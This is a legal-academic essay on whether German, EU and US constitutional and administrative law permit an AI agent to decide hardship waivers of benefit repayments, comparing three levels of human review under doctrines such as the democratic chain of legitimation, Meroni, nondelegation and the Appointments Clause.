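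The opposing view is that there is no gap, because the chain concerns who holds power and a device holds none. Engel notes that traffic lights replaced police officers at road junctions long ago. German law treats a red light as an order of the traffic authority, binding on every driver who sees it, and nobody thinks the light itself needs to be appointed. The authority decided when the light should turn red, and the light displays that decision each time. A program that calculates tax works in the same way. Officials decided how to treat each type of case when they approved the rules, so every tax bill carries out a decision that people in the chain have already made.

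The office-holder argument is too broad if it rules out the tax program, which German authorities have used for decades without constitutional trouble. The instrument argument relies on a comparison with traffic lights and tax programs, where an official decided the content of every output beforehand. The comparison holds only for systems that share this feature.

### A model that no official wrote

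No official determined the content of an AI agent's decisions. The department wrote instructions, but nobody in the chain determined how a learned model would apply them to the question of whether the claimant's rent makes repayment an undue hardship.

Defenders of the instrument view can reply that officials often use means they don't fully control. The federal statute on the use of force lists police dogs alongside handcuffs and water cannon, and a dog's bite counts as the state's act even though nobody programmed the dog's behaviour. But the handler decides whom the dog should stop. An official who uses an unpredictable instrument still makes the decision, as long as the instrument only carries it out.

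German law draws much the same line for private firms. A towing company that removes a car on police orders is an administrative helper, and the removal is an act of the police, because an officer decided that the car had to be removed. An engineer at a private testing organisation who decides whether a car is roadworthy exercises public power in their own name, which requires a statute and state supervision. Engel adds that such transfers need an explicit justification, such as the private body's superior expertise. In variant C the agent, like the engineer, applies an open standard to an individual case and announces a result. But it can't have the engineer's legal status, because only a person can hold it.

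A better version of the instrument view places the official's decision earlier. On this view, the department adopts the agent's future decisions as its own when it chooses the model, instructs it, tests it on old files and approves the results. This is partly right, but the department can adopt only what it knows. It knows every outcome in advance when it sets a fixed threshold, whereas testing a model shows only how often the model agrees with officials. Suppose the agent agrees with experienced officials on 97 of 100 old files. The department can decide to accept that rate, but it has decided nothing about the future claimants on whose cases the agent and the officials would disagree. The adoption also lapses when the supplier replaces the model, because the department's test results are then for software it no longer uses.

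The substantive link also assumes that instructions work. Engel describes an experiment in which researchers gave four language models variants of the trolley problem, where sacrificing one person saves five, and then told them to reason from fixed moral duties, from consequences, or from a balance of the two. Gemini's answers changed readily with the instruction, Mistral's changed somewhat, and Llama's hardly changed. The researchers had difficulty getting Claude to decide based on consequences.

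The experiment shows that a department cannot assume that a model will obey and has to test whether it does. It doesn't show how a model would respond to a ministerial circular on rent, because suppliers have particular reasons to make their models hold firm on questions of killing, and newer models may follow instructions more closely. Officials also ignore circulars, but a superior can discipline them, and their reasons for ignoring one do not come from a private company's training methods.

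### Whether control can replace the missing appointment

If the personal link is missing, the remaining option is to try to strengthen the substantive link until the overall level of legitimation is high enough. A department can supervise an agent in ways it can't supervise officials. It can record every step the agent takes, rerun old cases after changing an instruction, and correct the agent everywhere at once, whereas a circular to officials takes effect office by office. These advantages ought to count, since the court looks to the effectiveness of legitimation and not its form.

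The water board decision is the best precedent for this approach. It allowed people without full personal legitimation to make binding decisions because a statute defined their powers and properly appointed officials supervised them. A legislature could try to meet both conditions for an agent. But the court was speaking of bodies outside direct state administration, and a ministry's benefits department belongs to that administration, although some German benefits come from self-governing bodies such as the Federal Employment Agency. The court also relied on the fact that the water boards added to democracy by giving a say to the people their decisions affected, which an agent does not do.

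The importance of this difference depends on a dispute that the water board decision did not settle. Brandl-Michel (2021), in *Maßstäbe demokratischer Legitimation*, distinguishes monist from pluralist readings of the Basic Law. Monists hold that legitimation flows only from the people as a whole, through the constitution, appointments, statutes and control. Pluralists also count fair procedures, the participation of those affected and good results. A pluralist could accept an agent that heard claimants promptly and decided their cases well, while a monist would still ask what had replaced the appointment. Brandl-Michel finds that the debate has cooled and most participants now allow some alternative forms of legitimation, but there is still no consensus even on this. Klafki favours a broader concept of legitimacy but warns against letting supposed output legitimacy erode fundamental norms.

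There is also the practical obstacle that substantive control is tightest where the statute leaves nothing to judge, which is where a missing appointment matters least. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act follows the same logic by allowing fully automated decisions only where they involve no discretion. Parliament could strengthen its control over the agent by replacing "undue" and "may" in the waiver statute with a detailed formula, but it would then give up the individual judgement that those words call for.

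### The hardship case under German law

Assuming the department is a German authority, Variant A satisfies every test. An appointed official studies the file and makes the decision, guided by the statute and the minister's instructions. The agent is an administrative helper whose draft is not binding. The official must be free in practice to reject the draft, which is realistic because they spend half an hour on the file.

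Variant B passes any purely formal test, because a public servant with an unbroken chain of appointment approves every letter. That approval also satisfies the wording of Article 33(4). But nobody in the chain exercises judgement on the letters. This distinguishes variant B from the long-standing practice, which the department might cite, of senior officials signing letters they barely read. When a head of section signs a subordinate's draft in 18 seconds, the subordinate has studied the file and also holds an office. If the Constitutional Court meant what it said about effectiveness, the official in variant B has a right of final decision that they cannot use, and the decisions fall short of the required level of legitimation. No decision of the court settles the point, however, and a court that looked only at appointments and signatures would uphold the arrangement.

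Variant C fails on the office-holder view. On the instrument view, the result depends on whether the department determined the outcomes, and it does so only partly when a learned model applies an open standard. Sampling does not make up for this. The call-in right in the 1995 decision lets an accountable authority take over a disputed case, but the authority must know that the case exists, and in variant C no official has seen 49 of every 50 cases. Article 33(4) is a further difficulty, because decisions by public servants would become the exception.

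German law on discretion offers variant C a narrower route. An authority that has discretion must use it, or its decision is unlawful. But it may use its discretion partly in advance, through guidelines for typical cases, provided it leaves room for unusual ones. A department could write detailed guidelines on hardship, let the agent apply them to typical files and send the rest to officials. For typical files, the agent would then be much closer to the traffic light. The weak point is recognising which cases are unusual. If the claimant's rent looks high only because she needs a spare room for a disabled child's carer, and the agent files her case as typical, no official will read it.

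## European Union limits on delegating discretion

German constitutional law starts with the appointment of the person who decides, while the Court of Justice of the European Union has paid more attention to how much discretion a body receives and who makes the final choice when public aims conflict. Under Union law, an AI agent's lack of an appointment is therefore a smaller obstacle than the discretion it would have in applying an open-ended phrase such as "undue hardship".

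### Two lines to the voter

Under Article 10 of the Treaty on European Union, citizens are represented in two ways. They elect the European Parliament directly, and their national governments represent them in the European Council, where heads of state or government meet, and in the Council, where ministers meet. Those governments answer to national parliaments or to voters. The European Parliament and the Council together adopt most Union legislation. The European Commission, the Union's executive, carries out much of it, and Parliament can remove the whole Commission by a vote of censure.

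Union agencies are further from voters. The legislature creates these expert bodies by regulation and gives them their own legal personality, but the treaties contain no general rule on what powers they may hold. If an agency held a broad power, the Commission and national ministers could both disclaim responsibility for its decisions. The court's limits on delegation address this problem, although the court based them mainly on the division of powers between the institutions, not on Article 10.

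### Scrap iron and the Meroni doctrine

In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, the Union's forerunner, imposed a levy on firms that used scrap iron and spent the money subsidizing imported scrap. Its executive, the High Authority, let two bodies in Brussels, governed by Belgian private law, run the scheme. They calculated what each firm owed and could estimate a firm's purchases if it supplied no figures. Meroni, an Italian steel company, sued when the High Authority ordered it to pay.

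The Court of Justice annulled the order in 1958. The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions, and it could not avoid that duty by delegating the work to bodies that were not bound by it. It had also admitted that it adopted the two bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them. The court concluded that the High Authority had delegated a real power of decision, even though it issued the order in its own name.

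Under the Meroni doctrine, which the Court of Justice of the EU restated in 2024, an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can strictly review their use against objective criteria that the institution has set. Such a delegation cannot appreciably change the outcome. Delegating wide discretion, however, brings about an "actual transfer of responsibility", because the delegate's choices replace those of the institution. In the Meroni case, the High Authority had kept only a right to refuse its approval, which was not enough to prevent that transfer.

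The court bases the doctrine on the balance of powers between the institutions, which it regards as a fundamental guarantee of the treaties. It is most concerned with discretion over the basic issues of a policy area, which involves reconciling aims that may conflict.

### Romano, short selling and essential elements

In *Romano* (1981), the Court of Justice seemed to set a stricter rule. The case concerned the exchange rate for converting the Italian pension of a migrant worker who also received a Belgian invalidity benefit. An administrative commission of national officials had issued a decision on the matter. The Court held that the Council could not empower such a body to adopt acts with the force of law, so the commission's decision could guide national authorities but not bind them. Read broadly, the judgment would have stopped any agency from making binding general rules.

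The British government relied on both cases when it challenged a 2012 regulation on short selling, the sale of borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, ban the practice in an emergency. The Court of Justice upheld the regulation in 2014. ESMA could act only if a threat had cross-border implications and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It also had to consult others first, and its bans lapsed unless it renewed them. The court noted that *Meroni* had concerned private bodies, whereas the Union legislature had created ESMA. It rejected the broad reading of *Romano*, partly because the treaties now allow people to challenge agencies' acts in court.

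"Clearly defined" powers can still require a good deal of judgement, such as deciding whether markets face a serious threat. The regulation limited ESMA's power by specifying when the agency could use it, what it had to consider and how long its measures lasted.

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a legislative act may allow the Commission to adopt general rules that supplement or amend the act, but only on non-essential elements. The act must settle the essential elements itself and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power. In a 2012 case about surveillance of the Union's sea borders, the Court of Justice treated rules as essential if they required political choices between conflicting interests or interfered significantly with fundamental rights.

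On that standard, lawmakers must decide in the legislative act whether hardship may outweigh the recovery of public money, but they can delegate the list of documents a claimant must supply. Article 290 does not cover decisions in individual cases. But it would be odd if lawmakers could let an AI agent settle a basic trade-off case by case when they could not let the Commission settle it by a general rule.

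### Banco Popular

Resolution is the restructuring or sale of a failing bank outside ordinary insolvency proceedings. The Single Resolution Board, an agency, prepares resolution for the most significant banks in the banking union's member countries. The board adopts a resolution scheme only if the bank is failing or likely to fail, no other measure would save it in time, and resolution is in the public interest. It then sends the scheme, which may include selling the bank or writing down investors' claims, to the Commission.

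The regulation then lets the Commission propose, within 12 hours, that the Council object to the scheme, either because resolution would not serve the public interest or because of the sum that would come from a common fund. The Commission has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to it on other discretionary points. If an objection requires changes, the board has eight hours to make them.

The board adopted its scheme for Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, on 7 June 2017, and the Commission endorsed it the same day. According to MLex, Banco Santander bought the bank for one euro. The board and the Commission acted just as quickly in a later case involving a subsidiary of the Russian bank Sberbank. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, the board drew up valuation reports on 27 and 28 February 2022 and adopted the scheme on 1 March, and the Commission endorsed it that day.

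Two foundations challenged the board's resolution scheme for Banco Popular, and the General Court, the Union's lower court, accepted that they could. On the Commission's appeal, the Court of Justice held that they had challenged the wrong act. The scheme had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it, so the Commission must defend the resolution in court. By endorsing the scheme, the Commission also adopted the information and reasons in it. The Court of Justice followed the same approach in *Sberbank of Russia PAO v European Commission and Single Resolution Board* (2025), treating the board's scheme as a preparatory act.

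The procedure satisfied *Meroni* because the Commission or the Council makes the final assessment of the discretionary aspects. Either can replace the board's judgement with its own, whereas the High Authority in 1958 could only refuse. Before then, the Commission's representative may attend the board's executive sessions, join the debates and read every document, and the board must report the steps it takes to prepare a resolution. The Commission may therefore have been in contact with the board for days before an endorsement that takes only hours.

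The General Court had tried to separate the scheme's technical aspects, for which the board would be responsible, from its discretionary ones, but the Court of Justice found the two inextricably linked. The same problem can arise if a department says that its AI agent only establishes the facts while an official exercises the discretion. In a hardship case, for example, choosing which expenses count as unavoidable is part of deciding whether the hardship is undue.

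### What fast endorsement implies for AI

The Banco Popular judgment gives some support to the rapid sign-off in variant B. The court found that the endorsement was the Commission's own act despite its speed, relying on the Commission's legal powers and a passage in which the Commission expressed its "agreement" with the scheme and the board's reasons. It did not ask how long Commission staff had spent reading. A department could include a similar statement in 1,400 letters a day, however briefly its staff reviewed them.

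The comparison is weaker on the facts. The Commission was dealing with one bank and had a right to attend the meetings where the board prepared the scheme. The official in variant B first sees the claimant's case when the draft appears on the screen, and has 18 seconds to review it. The official's power also depends on the software. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", the official has roughly the power that was insufficient in 1958. If the official can rewrite the outcome and the reasons, the power resembles the Commission's, at least formally.

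It is uncertain whether the court would look beyond formal power to actual practice. It did so in *Meroni*, where it relied on the High Authority's admission about its own practice. In the Banco Popular case, it had to decide which act the foundations could challenge, and the regulation's text largely settled that. Even if an approval counts as the department's act, the decision can still be unlawful. Union courts require an authority to examine all the relevant facts of a case carefully and impartially, and an official who opens no documents relies entirely on the agent to do this.

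### Refusals that need no endorsement

The case of ABLV Bank, in Latvia, raised the question of whether the board may ever decide alone. On 13 February 2018 the US Treasury announced that it intended to designate the bank as a high money-laundering risk, and the bank lost the ability to make payments in dollars. Ten days later the European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail. The board decided the same day that resolution was not in the public interest, without asking the Commission to endorse that conclusion. Budinska's *Another Piece of the Puzzle of the Non-Delegation Doctrine?* treats the dispute that followed as one about when Union agencies may hold discretion.

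ABLV argued that *Meroni* did not allow the Single Resolution Board to decide by itself what happens to a bank. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument in *Sentenza della Corte (Grande Sezione)* (2025). The regulation involves the Commission and the Council when the board adopts a scheme, but not when it decides against one, and the court found this compatible with the case law on delegation. The court also reasoned that national authorities need to know how the procedure ended. In a statement on the ruling, the board welcomed the confirmation that it can make such decisions "without further endorsement by other European institutions".

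Refusing a hardship waiver leaves the ordinary duty to repay in place, much as the board's refusal left ABLV subject to national law. But the ruling is poor authority for letting an agent refuse waivers alone and requiring an official only to grant them. The board is a public body whose powers are defined by a regulation, and ABLV could sue it over the refusal. For the claimant, a refusal is also the outcome that most needs checking.

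### Who the delegate would be

It is unclear whether the *Meroni* doctrine applies to AI agents. The bodies in *Meroni*, the ESMA case and the bank cases could all hold powers and answer for them in court, which an AI agent cannot do.

A court could treat the supplier as the delegate. Like the Brussels bodies, it is private, and its choices in training the model affect borderline cases. The comparison is fairly close if the supplier also sets the thresholds for hardship or replaces the model without the department's consent. It is much weaker if the department instructs and tests a general-purpose model itself, because a supplier that has never read the waiver statute can influence decisions under it but hardly holds the power to make them.

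A court could also look at the agent's function. The Court of Justice objects when a delegate's choices replace those of the institution, and software can replace them even though it cannot own property or sign a contract. But a transfer of responsibility needs someone to receive it. When an agent chooses the outcome, the department remains legally responsible, although nobody in it made the choice. This is a different problem from the one the court addressed in *Meroni* in 1958, and it may be worse for accountability, since the Brussels bodies at least had staff who could explain their estimates.

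On the narrowest reading, *Meroni* covers neither the supplier nor the AI agent. The doctrine protects the balance between institutions, and a Union body that installs software does not formally give any of its powers to another body. A Union court would probably start from this reading, because it can address most of the same concerns through the rules on legal authority, careful examination and the duty to give reasons. *Meroni* would then guide how those rules should apply when an agent has a wide choice of outcomes.

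### Legal authority for automation

Galetta and Hofmann (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz kommt, das öffentliche Recht bleibt*, derive limits on automated decisions from general principles of Union public law. They start from Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires a basis in law for any limitation of a fundamental right, and describe this requirement as a kind of built-in limit on transferring decisions to automated systems.

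They rely on a case about a copyright directive that required online platforms to monitor uploads for infringements. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that legislation restricting rights in this way must contain clear and precise rules on its scope and application, and that the need for such rules is greater when the interference results from an automated process. A program's code may function like an administrative guideline, but it cannot supply those rules because it is not law and citizens cannot read it in an official publication.

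In another 2022 judgment, on the screening of air passengers' data, the court went further and held that the requirement to fix criteria in advance rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. Galetta and Hofmann read this as excluding systems that prevent human review because nobody can tell which information they used or how it affected the result. They do not read it as a ban on a type of technology. They think the court might be similarly critical of decisions made with large language models.

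That reading could allow an AI agent whose model stays fixed between updates and which records the documents it consulted. It is harder to show how much weight the agent gave each document. A supplier's update can also change that weight, just as self-learning would.

Galetta and Hofmann argue that authorities might in some cases have a duty to use automated systems, because the Charter gives people a right to have Union bodies handle their affairs within a reasonable time. They also doubt that lawmakers can confine automation to decisions without discretion, as Germany's Section 35a tries to do, because programmers build interpretations and judgements into the software. Union law has no equivalent of Section 35a, but the data protection regulation for Union bodies restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, in terms close to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation.

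The Commission's own rules began with its 2023 guidelines on publicly available generative AI tools. Staff were never to copy output directly into public documents, especially legally binding ones, or rely on the tools for critical and time-sensitive work. They also had to check every answer for bias and errors. An official who followed these guidelines could not have used such a tool to prepare a bank resolution overnight. In January 2024 the Commission adopted a broader plan for its own use of AI, which included internal guidance for staff and a risk-based assessment of its systems. Internal rules can constrain officials, but they cannot provide the basis in law that Article 52(1) requires.

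### The hardship case in a Union body

The Union does not pay ordinary welfare benefits, but suppose Parliament and the Council set up an agency to pay an allowance, under a regulation that lets it waive repayment in cases of undue hardship. This power is probably compatible with *Meroni*, because a single waiver settles no basic issue of economic or social policy, and a court can review it against the regulation's purpose and the facts of the household's case. The regulation would be safer if it also listed the circumstances the agency must consider, as the short-selling regulation did for ESMA.

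Variant A raises no delegation problem, because an agency official studies the draft and can replace both the outcome and the reasons, and the agency answers for the decision before the Court of Justice.

The decision in variant B would also count as the agency's own. The claimant could challenge it, and the agency could not defend itself by saying that the agent wrote the reasons. Her stronger argument would be that the agency had not examined her case carefully. If she could show that the official had no time to open the rent statement, the agency would have to prove that the agent had taken the statement into account and that the reasons in the letter explain the result.

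Variant C comes closest to the delegation that *Meroni* forbids. The agent decides thousands of cases under the word "undue" and so sets the balance between hardship and public money, which begins to look like policy. The agency's management could take that choice back by issuing guidelines for typical cases, as a German authority might. The agency would still need the regulation to authorise decisions made without an official, and its officials would need a way to change individual outcomes. In cases outside the sample, a claimant's objection must therefore bring her file to an official with the power to decide it afresh.

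## American nondelegation and subdelegation doctrine

The Court of Justice of the European Union has mostly relied on *Meroni* to decide how much power an institution may hand over, and to whom. American courts apply separate rules to four questions, and an agency that used an AI agent could satisfy some of the rules while breaking others:

- May Congress give the power away?
- May a private party hold it?
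- May an agency that received it from Congress pass it to an outsider?
- Must whoever wields it be a properly appointed officer?

### Congress and the intelligible principle

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. The nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress may hand that power to others, but the limit is loose. In *J.W. Hampton* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let the president adjust import duties by up to half to even out production costs at home and abroad. It did so because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow. Under this test, Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the power, and it must give more guidance when the power affects the whole economy than when it settles a narrow technical point. The court has struck down statutes for lack of such a principle in only two cases,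 both in 1935.

A power to waive debts that would cause "undue hardship" would easily pass the test, since the court has accepted statutes requiring agencies to regulate in the "public interest" or to set "just and reasonable" rates. The department's purchase of an AI agent would not change this, because the test concerns what Congress gave the agency, not how the agency does its work.

The doctrine draws on a popular picture of democracy in which voters express their wishes at elections, Congress writes those wishes into statutes, and agencies apply the statutes mechanically. Jackson (2024), in *Administration as Democratic Trustee Representation*, discusses this picture as the "transmission belt" model. On this model, an agency that makes its own policy interrupts the transmission of the people's will. The model's ideal administration is a "machine without a mind", a description that an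 AI agent might seem to fit better than any official could.

Jackson rejects the model because it depends on fictions. A country of hundreds of millions has no single will on most policies, members of Congress have different intentions, and officials routinely make value choices that no statute contains. People who voted for Congress expressed no view on whether the claimant's rent makes repayment an undue hardship, so an agent that appears to pass on their answer has supplied its own. Jackson would instead treat administrators as trustees, who use their own judgement on citizens' behalf and anticipate the objections citizens could raise. An agent can list likely objections, but it has nothing to lose by ignoring them, so under the trustee model some official would still have to face the objectors.

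### Private power over other people

In *Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. The court objected that Congress had given power to private persons whose interests often conflicted with those of the people they bound. Congress then passed a new statute under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them. The court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite* (1940) because the boards worked under the agency's authority and surveillance.

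In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied both precedents to a charge on American phone bills. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter, a private non-profit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates the fund's expenses and adds up the companies' revenue forecasts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the expenses by the total revenue to get the percentage of its revenue that each company must pay. For the first quarter of 2022 it was 25.2%, so a company expecting $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million.

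An association of telephone companies owns the corporation, so the arrangement slightly resembles *Carter Coal*, but the court found by six votes to three that the FCC had kept all the decision-making power. The FCC appoints the corporation's board and approves its budget. The corporation may not make policy and must ask the FCC what to do when a rule is unclear. Anyone aggrieved by its actions can have the FCC consider the matter afresh. The corporation calculates revenue by simple addition. Its expense estimates take more work, but the FCC's rules fix who qualifies for a subsidy and how to calculate it.

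An agency could impose similar terms on an AI agent, including an instruction to refer unclear points of law to officials. That instruction works only if the agent recognises when a point is unclear. An agent that confidently reads "undue" to exclude the cost of a carer's room would not refer the question.

The appeals court had suspected both that Congress gave the FCC too much power and that the FCC gave the corporation too much, and it held the combination unconstitutional even if neither delegation was on its own. The Supreme Court rejected this, because the rule against executive lawmaking and the rule against private government address different wrongs. A claimant therefore could not win by combining a complaint about the vagueness of "undue" with one about the supplier's influence if neither succeeded alone.

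Some justices would change these rules. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two others, argued in dissent that the court lets Congress avoid responsibility for hard choices. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate ban on private delegation.

### When silence counts as approval

The FCC has 14 days to change the quarterly rate after publishing it. If it does nothing, the rate is "deemed approved" under its regulations. The challengers argued that a private corporation's figures could therefore become binding without the FCC's agreement. The court replied that the FCC had already agreed by then. The corporation submits its expense estimates at least 60 days before the quarter begins and its revenue totals at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews them, revises them if necessary, calculates the rate and publishes it. The 14 days only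 give the agency another chance to change the rate.

Variant C has the default but not the earlier approval. The agent's refusal takes effect when the letter goes out, and it stands unless an official happens to sample the case or the claimant objects. Approving the agent's instructions doesn't amount to approving every outcome in advance, because a department that approves instructions containing the word "undue" doesn't know which claimants will lose. The FCC, by contrast, approves the actual number that companies will pay. Holding each refusal for 14 days so that an official could stop it wouldn't be enough either. Unless somebody had adopted the outcome before the period began, the department's only approval would be its silence.

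The challengers also complained that the FCC approved the corporation's figures so regularly that its review was a rubber stamp. The court held that it did not matter how often the FCC changed the figures. It was enough that the recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". One reason was that a low rate of changes is ambiguous. Officials may be paying no attention, but they may also be settling disagreements informally before the corporation submits its figures, or the task may leave little to disagree about.

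This reasoning helps variant B, in which an official signs off on every case, but the innocent explanations fit it poorly. Nobody discusses a claimant's file with the agent before the draft appears, and applying "undue hardship" leaves much room for disagreement. A record of 18 seconds per case is also much more direct evidence of inattention than a low rejection rate.

### Passing a decision to an outsider

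Even if Congress validly gives an agency a power, the agency can pass it on unlawfully. Whether such subdelegation is lawful depends mainly on the statute. The leading case is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies. A 1996 act required the FCC to decide which parts of their networks the established local telephone companies had to share with new competitors. The FCC had to consider whether lack of access to a part would "impair" a competitor's service. It found impairment nationwide for one type of switch but let state commissions make exceptions for local markets.

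The court held that an agency may normally subdelegate to its own subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but needs Congress's authorisation to subdelegate to outsiders, public or private. The agency plainly remains responsible for its subordinates' decisions, but when an outsider decides, it is less clear who is accountable, and the outsider may pursue goals that differ from the agency's.

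Agencies may still make an outsider's consent a reasonable condition of their own approval, as when a federal park required drivers to hold a permit from the neighbouring town. They may also have outsiders collect facts and give advice, but they may not rubber-stamp that advice. A vague right of final review does not save an unlawful subdelegation. The FCC had allowed dissatisfied companies to ask it for a ruling, but gave no assurance of when, or whether, it would respond. For variant C, this suggests that an appeal to a human official would count for little if the official could leave it unanswered while the department collected the debt.

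Stephenson (2021), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, explains that the FCC came close to a lawful scheme. The states could have sent it reports and recommendations, and it could have accepted most or all of them, provided it made an explicit decision each time and companies could challenge that decision. Stephenson, a former clerk to the judge who wrote the opinion, also finds it hard to say when reliance on advice becomes a rubber stamp. The prohibition therefore might rule out variant B, but it isn't clear that it does. The Supreme Court's tolerance of freely given approval doesn't resolve the question, because that ruling concerned the Constitution, whereas the D.C. Circuit was interpreting a statute.

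The FCC defended its scheme by arguing that the states knew local markets better, but the court gave this no weight. Stephenson thinks the rule may produce less accurate decisions, but defends it because it discourages agencies from handing off hard choices. If a court treated an AI agent as an outsider, a department could not justify using it by pointing to a lower error rate.

Small differences in a statute's wording can affect whether an agency may let others decide. In *Batterton v. Francis* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a federal regulation that let states decide whether fathers out of work because of a labour dispute counted as unemployed for a benefits programme. The statute required unemployment to be determined "in accordance with standards prescribed by the Secretary", which left more room for others to decide than a direct order to the secretary would have. Similar wording would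 give a department a better case for using an AI agent to apply detailed written standards on hardship.

The usual distinction between subordinates and outsiders does not fit AI agents neatly. If the department runs the model on its own computers and writes the model's instructions, the department remains responsible, as it does when a subordinate decides. But the model's supplier is an outsider, and the court's worry about drifting goals applies whenever the supplier's training choices or updates change who gets a waiver.

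### Officers of the United States

The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to nominate principal officers, subject to the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president, the courts or department heads appoint inferior officers. The clause does not cover ordinary employees. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the judges who conduct the Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house hearings were officers, because they had continuing positions established by law and exercised significant discretion, such as in taking testimony and ruling on evidence. The commission's staff had selected them, which the clause does not allow. The investment adviser who had lost his case won a new hearing before a different judge.

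*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent office judges who could cancel a patent, with no superior in the executive branch able to reverse them. The secretary of commerce had appointed them, which is enough for inferior officers, but the court held that only a principal officer could make the executive branch's final decision. It therefore gave the director of the office, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, the power to review their decisions, but did not require the director to review every one.

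An agent cannot be an officer, because only a person can hold an office. This could mean either that an agent may not exercise an officer's authority or that the Appointments Clause does not apply to equipment, a disagreement that also appears in the German debate over office-holders and instruments. The dispute may not arise for a first decision on a small debt, because the clerk who makes it is probably an employee and replacing the clerk takes no power away from an officer. The judge who hears the claimant's appeal is probably an officer, so replacing that judge would be much harder to defend. But a single agent could decide every hardship case in the country, which would give it more influence over the meaning of "undue" than any clerk has. Courts have not said whether such volume turns minor work into significant authority.

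*Arthrex* gives variant C some support. A department could argue that a Senate-confirmed official can reverse any of the agent's decisions, even though that official reads almost none of them. The patent director, however, can rely on judges who have studied each case. In variant C, the reviewer might be the first person to study a file, and most files never reach a reviewer.

### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

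On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator of business, from dismissal by the president. The court voted six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld such protection (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The majority quoted James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" in which officers of every rank depend on the president, and the president depends on the community. It did not decide how the rule applies to the Federal Reserve and certain specialised courts.

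Madison's chain resembles the German one, but the German chain begins with appointment, while the American court relies mainly on removal. It reasoned that subordinates who exercise the president's power stay accountable to the president, and through the president to the people, only if the president can dismiss them.

The decision concerned human officers, but its reasoning has consequences for AI agents. The prospect of dismissal makes officials follow instructions. An agency can't threaten software with dismissal, but it can switch an AI agent off or change its instructions in every office overnight. If democratic control means that an elected president's instructions take effect, a president could have more control over an AI agent than over a tenured civil servant. By the same logic, the court might object to a statute that required an agency to keep using a model the president wanted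 to replace.

The president would still lack full control where a supplier's training determined how the model responded, because the president cannot dismiss the supplier's engineers. Close control also has a drawback. If the White House ordered the department to reject every waiver whatever the facts, an agent might comply at once and in every case, whereas an official could refuse on the ground that the statute requires a judgement on each case.

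Human officials may also become less willing to refuse. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad", and noted that the court made no exception for the civil service rules that protect many federal workers from arbitrary dismissal. If later courts extend the ruling to those workers, an official who studies each file in variant A could be fired for granting too many waivers. Officials' supposed independence would then matter less when comparing them with agents.

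### The one who decides must hear

A properly appointed official with the legal power to decide may also have to consider the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with an order by the secretary of agriculture that capped the rates livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner had taken the testimony. The agents alleged that the secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence or the arguments and had relied on conversations with staff.

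The statute required a "full hearing". The court held that subordinates could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the decision-maker must consider and weigh the evidence. The secretary's statement in the order that he had considered it was not conclusive. On this reading, an AI agent may summarise the claimant's file, as the secretary's staff might have done. But an official who approves the outcome without considering the evidence at all is doing what the livestock agents accused the secretary of doing.

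The rule proved difficult to enforce. When the case went back to the trial court, the secretary answered written questions and testified about how he had reached his decision. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court declared the order void because the agents had not received a full hearing, since they had no fair chance to learn and answer the government's claims. But the Court added that judges should not probe the secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required. In 1941, in the same dispute, it held that he should not have been questioned about his reasoning, just as a judge should not be. Since *Overton Park* (1971), courts have generally allowed such questioning only after a strong showing of bad faith, or where the agency made no formal findings to explain its decision.

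Claimants can therefore rarely prove that an official broke this duty, but software may make proof easier. The approval system in variant B records when the official opened a draft, which documents they viewed and when they approved the draft. A court could read those records without asking what the official was thinking. The government might reply that they fall outside the official record of the case, or that they reveal internal deliberation. That objection is weaker for timestamps than for notes in which officials discuss a case, and the reasons for shielding an official's thinking from inquiry fit an agent's activity log poorly.

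### The tool argument and the expertise argument

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that these doctrines leave agencies considerable room to use machine learning. People must specify a learning algorithm's goal in mathematical terms, so officials who use one must state their aims more precisely than many statutes do. That makes the intelligible principle test easy to satisfy. The algorithm also has no business interests of its own, so the conflict of interest that troubled the court in *Carter Coal* does not arise. Because officials choose the system, set its goal and decide what to do with its output, it resembles a measuring instrument more than a delegate.

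This argument suits the predictive systems of its time. If officials ask a model which factories are most likely to break pollution rules, they can define the goal as making the fewest wrong predictions and later inspect the factories to check the results. But when an agent decides on hardship, the department states the goal in ordinary language, because nobody has a formula for "undue", and the supplier sets most of the mathematical goals used in training. The supplier's interests can conflict with the department's, even though the software has none of its own. A supplier paid for each completed case, for example, would profit from a model that closed files quickly.

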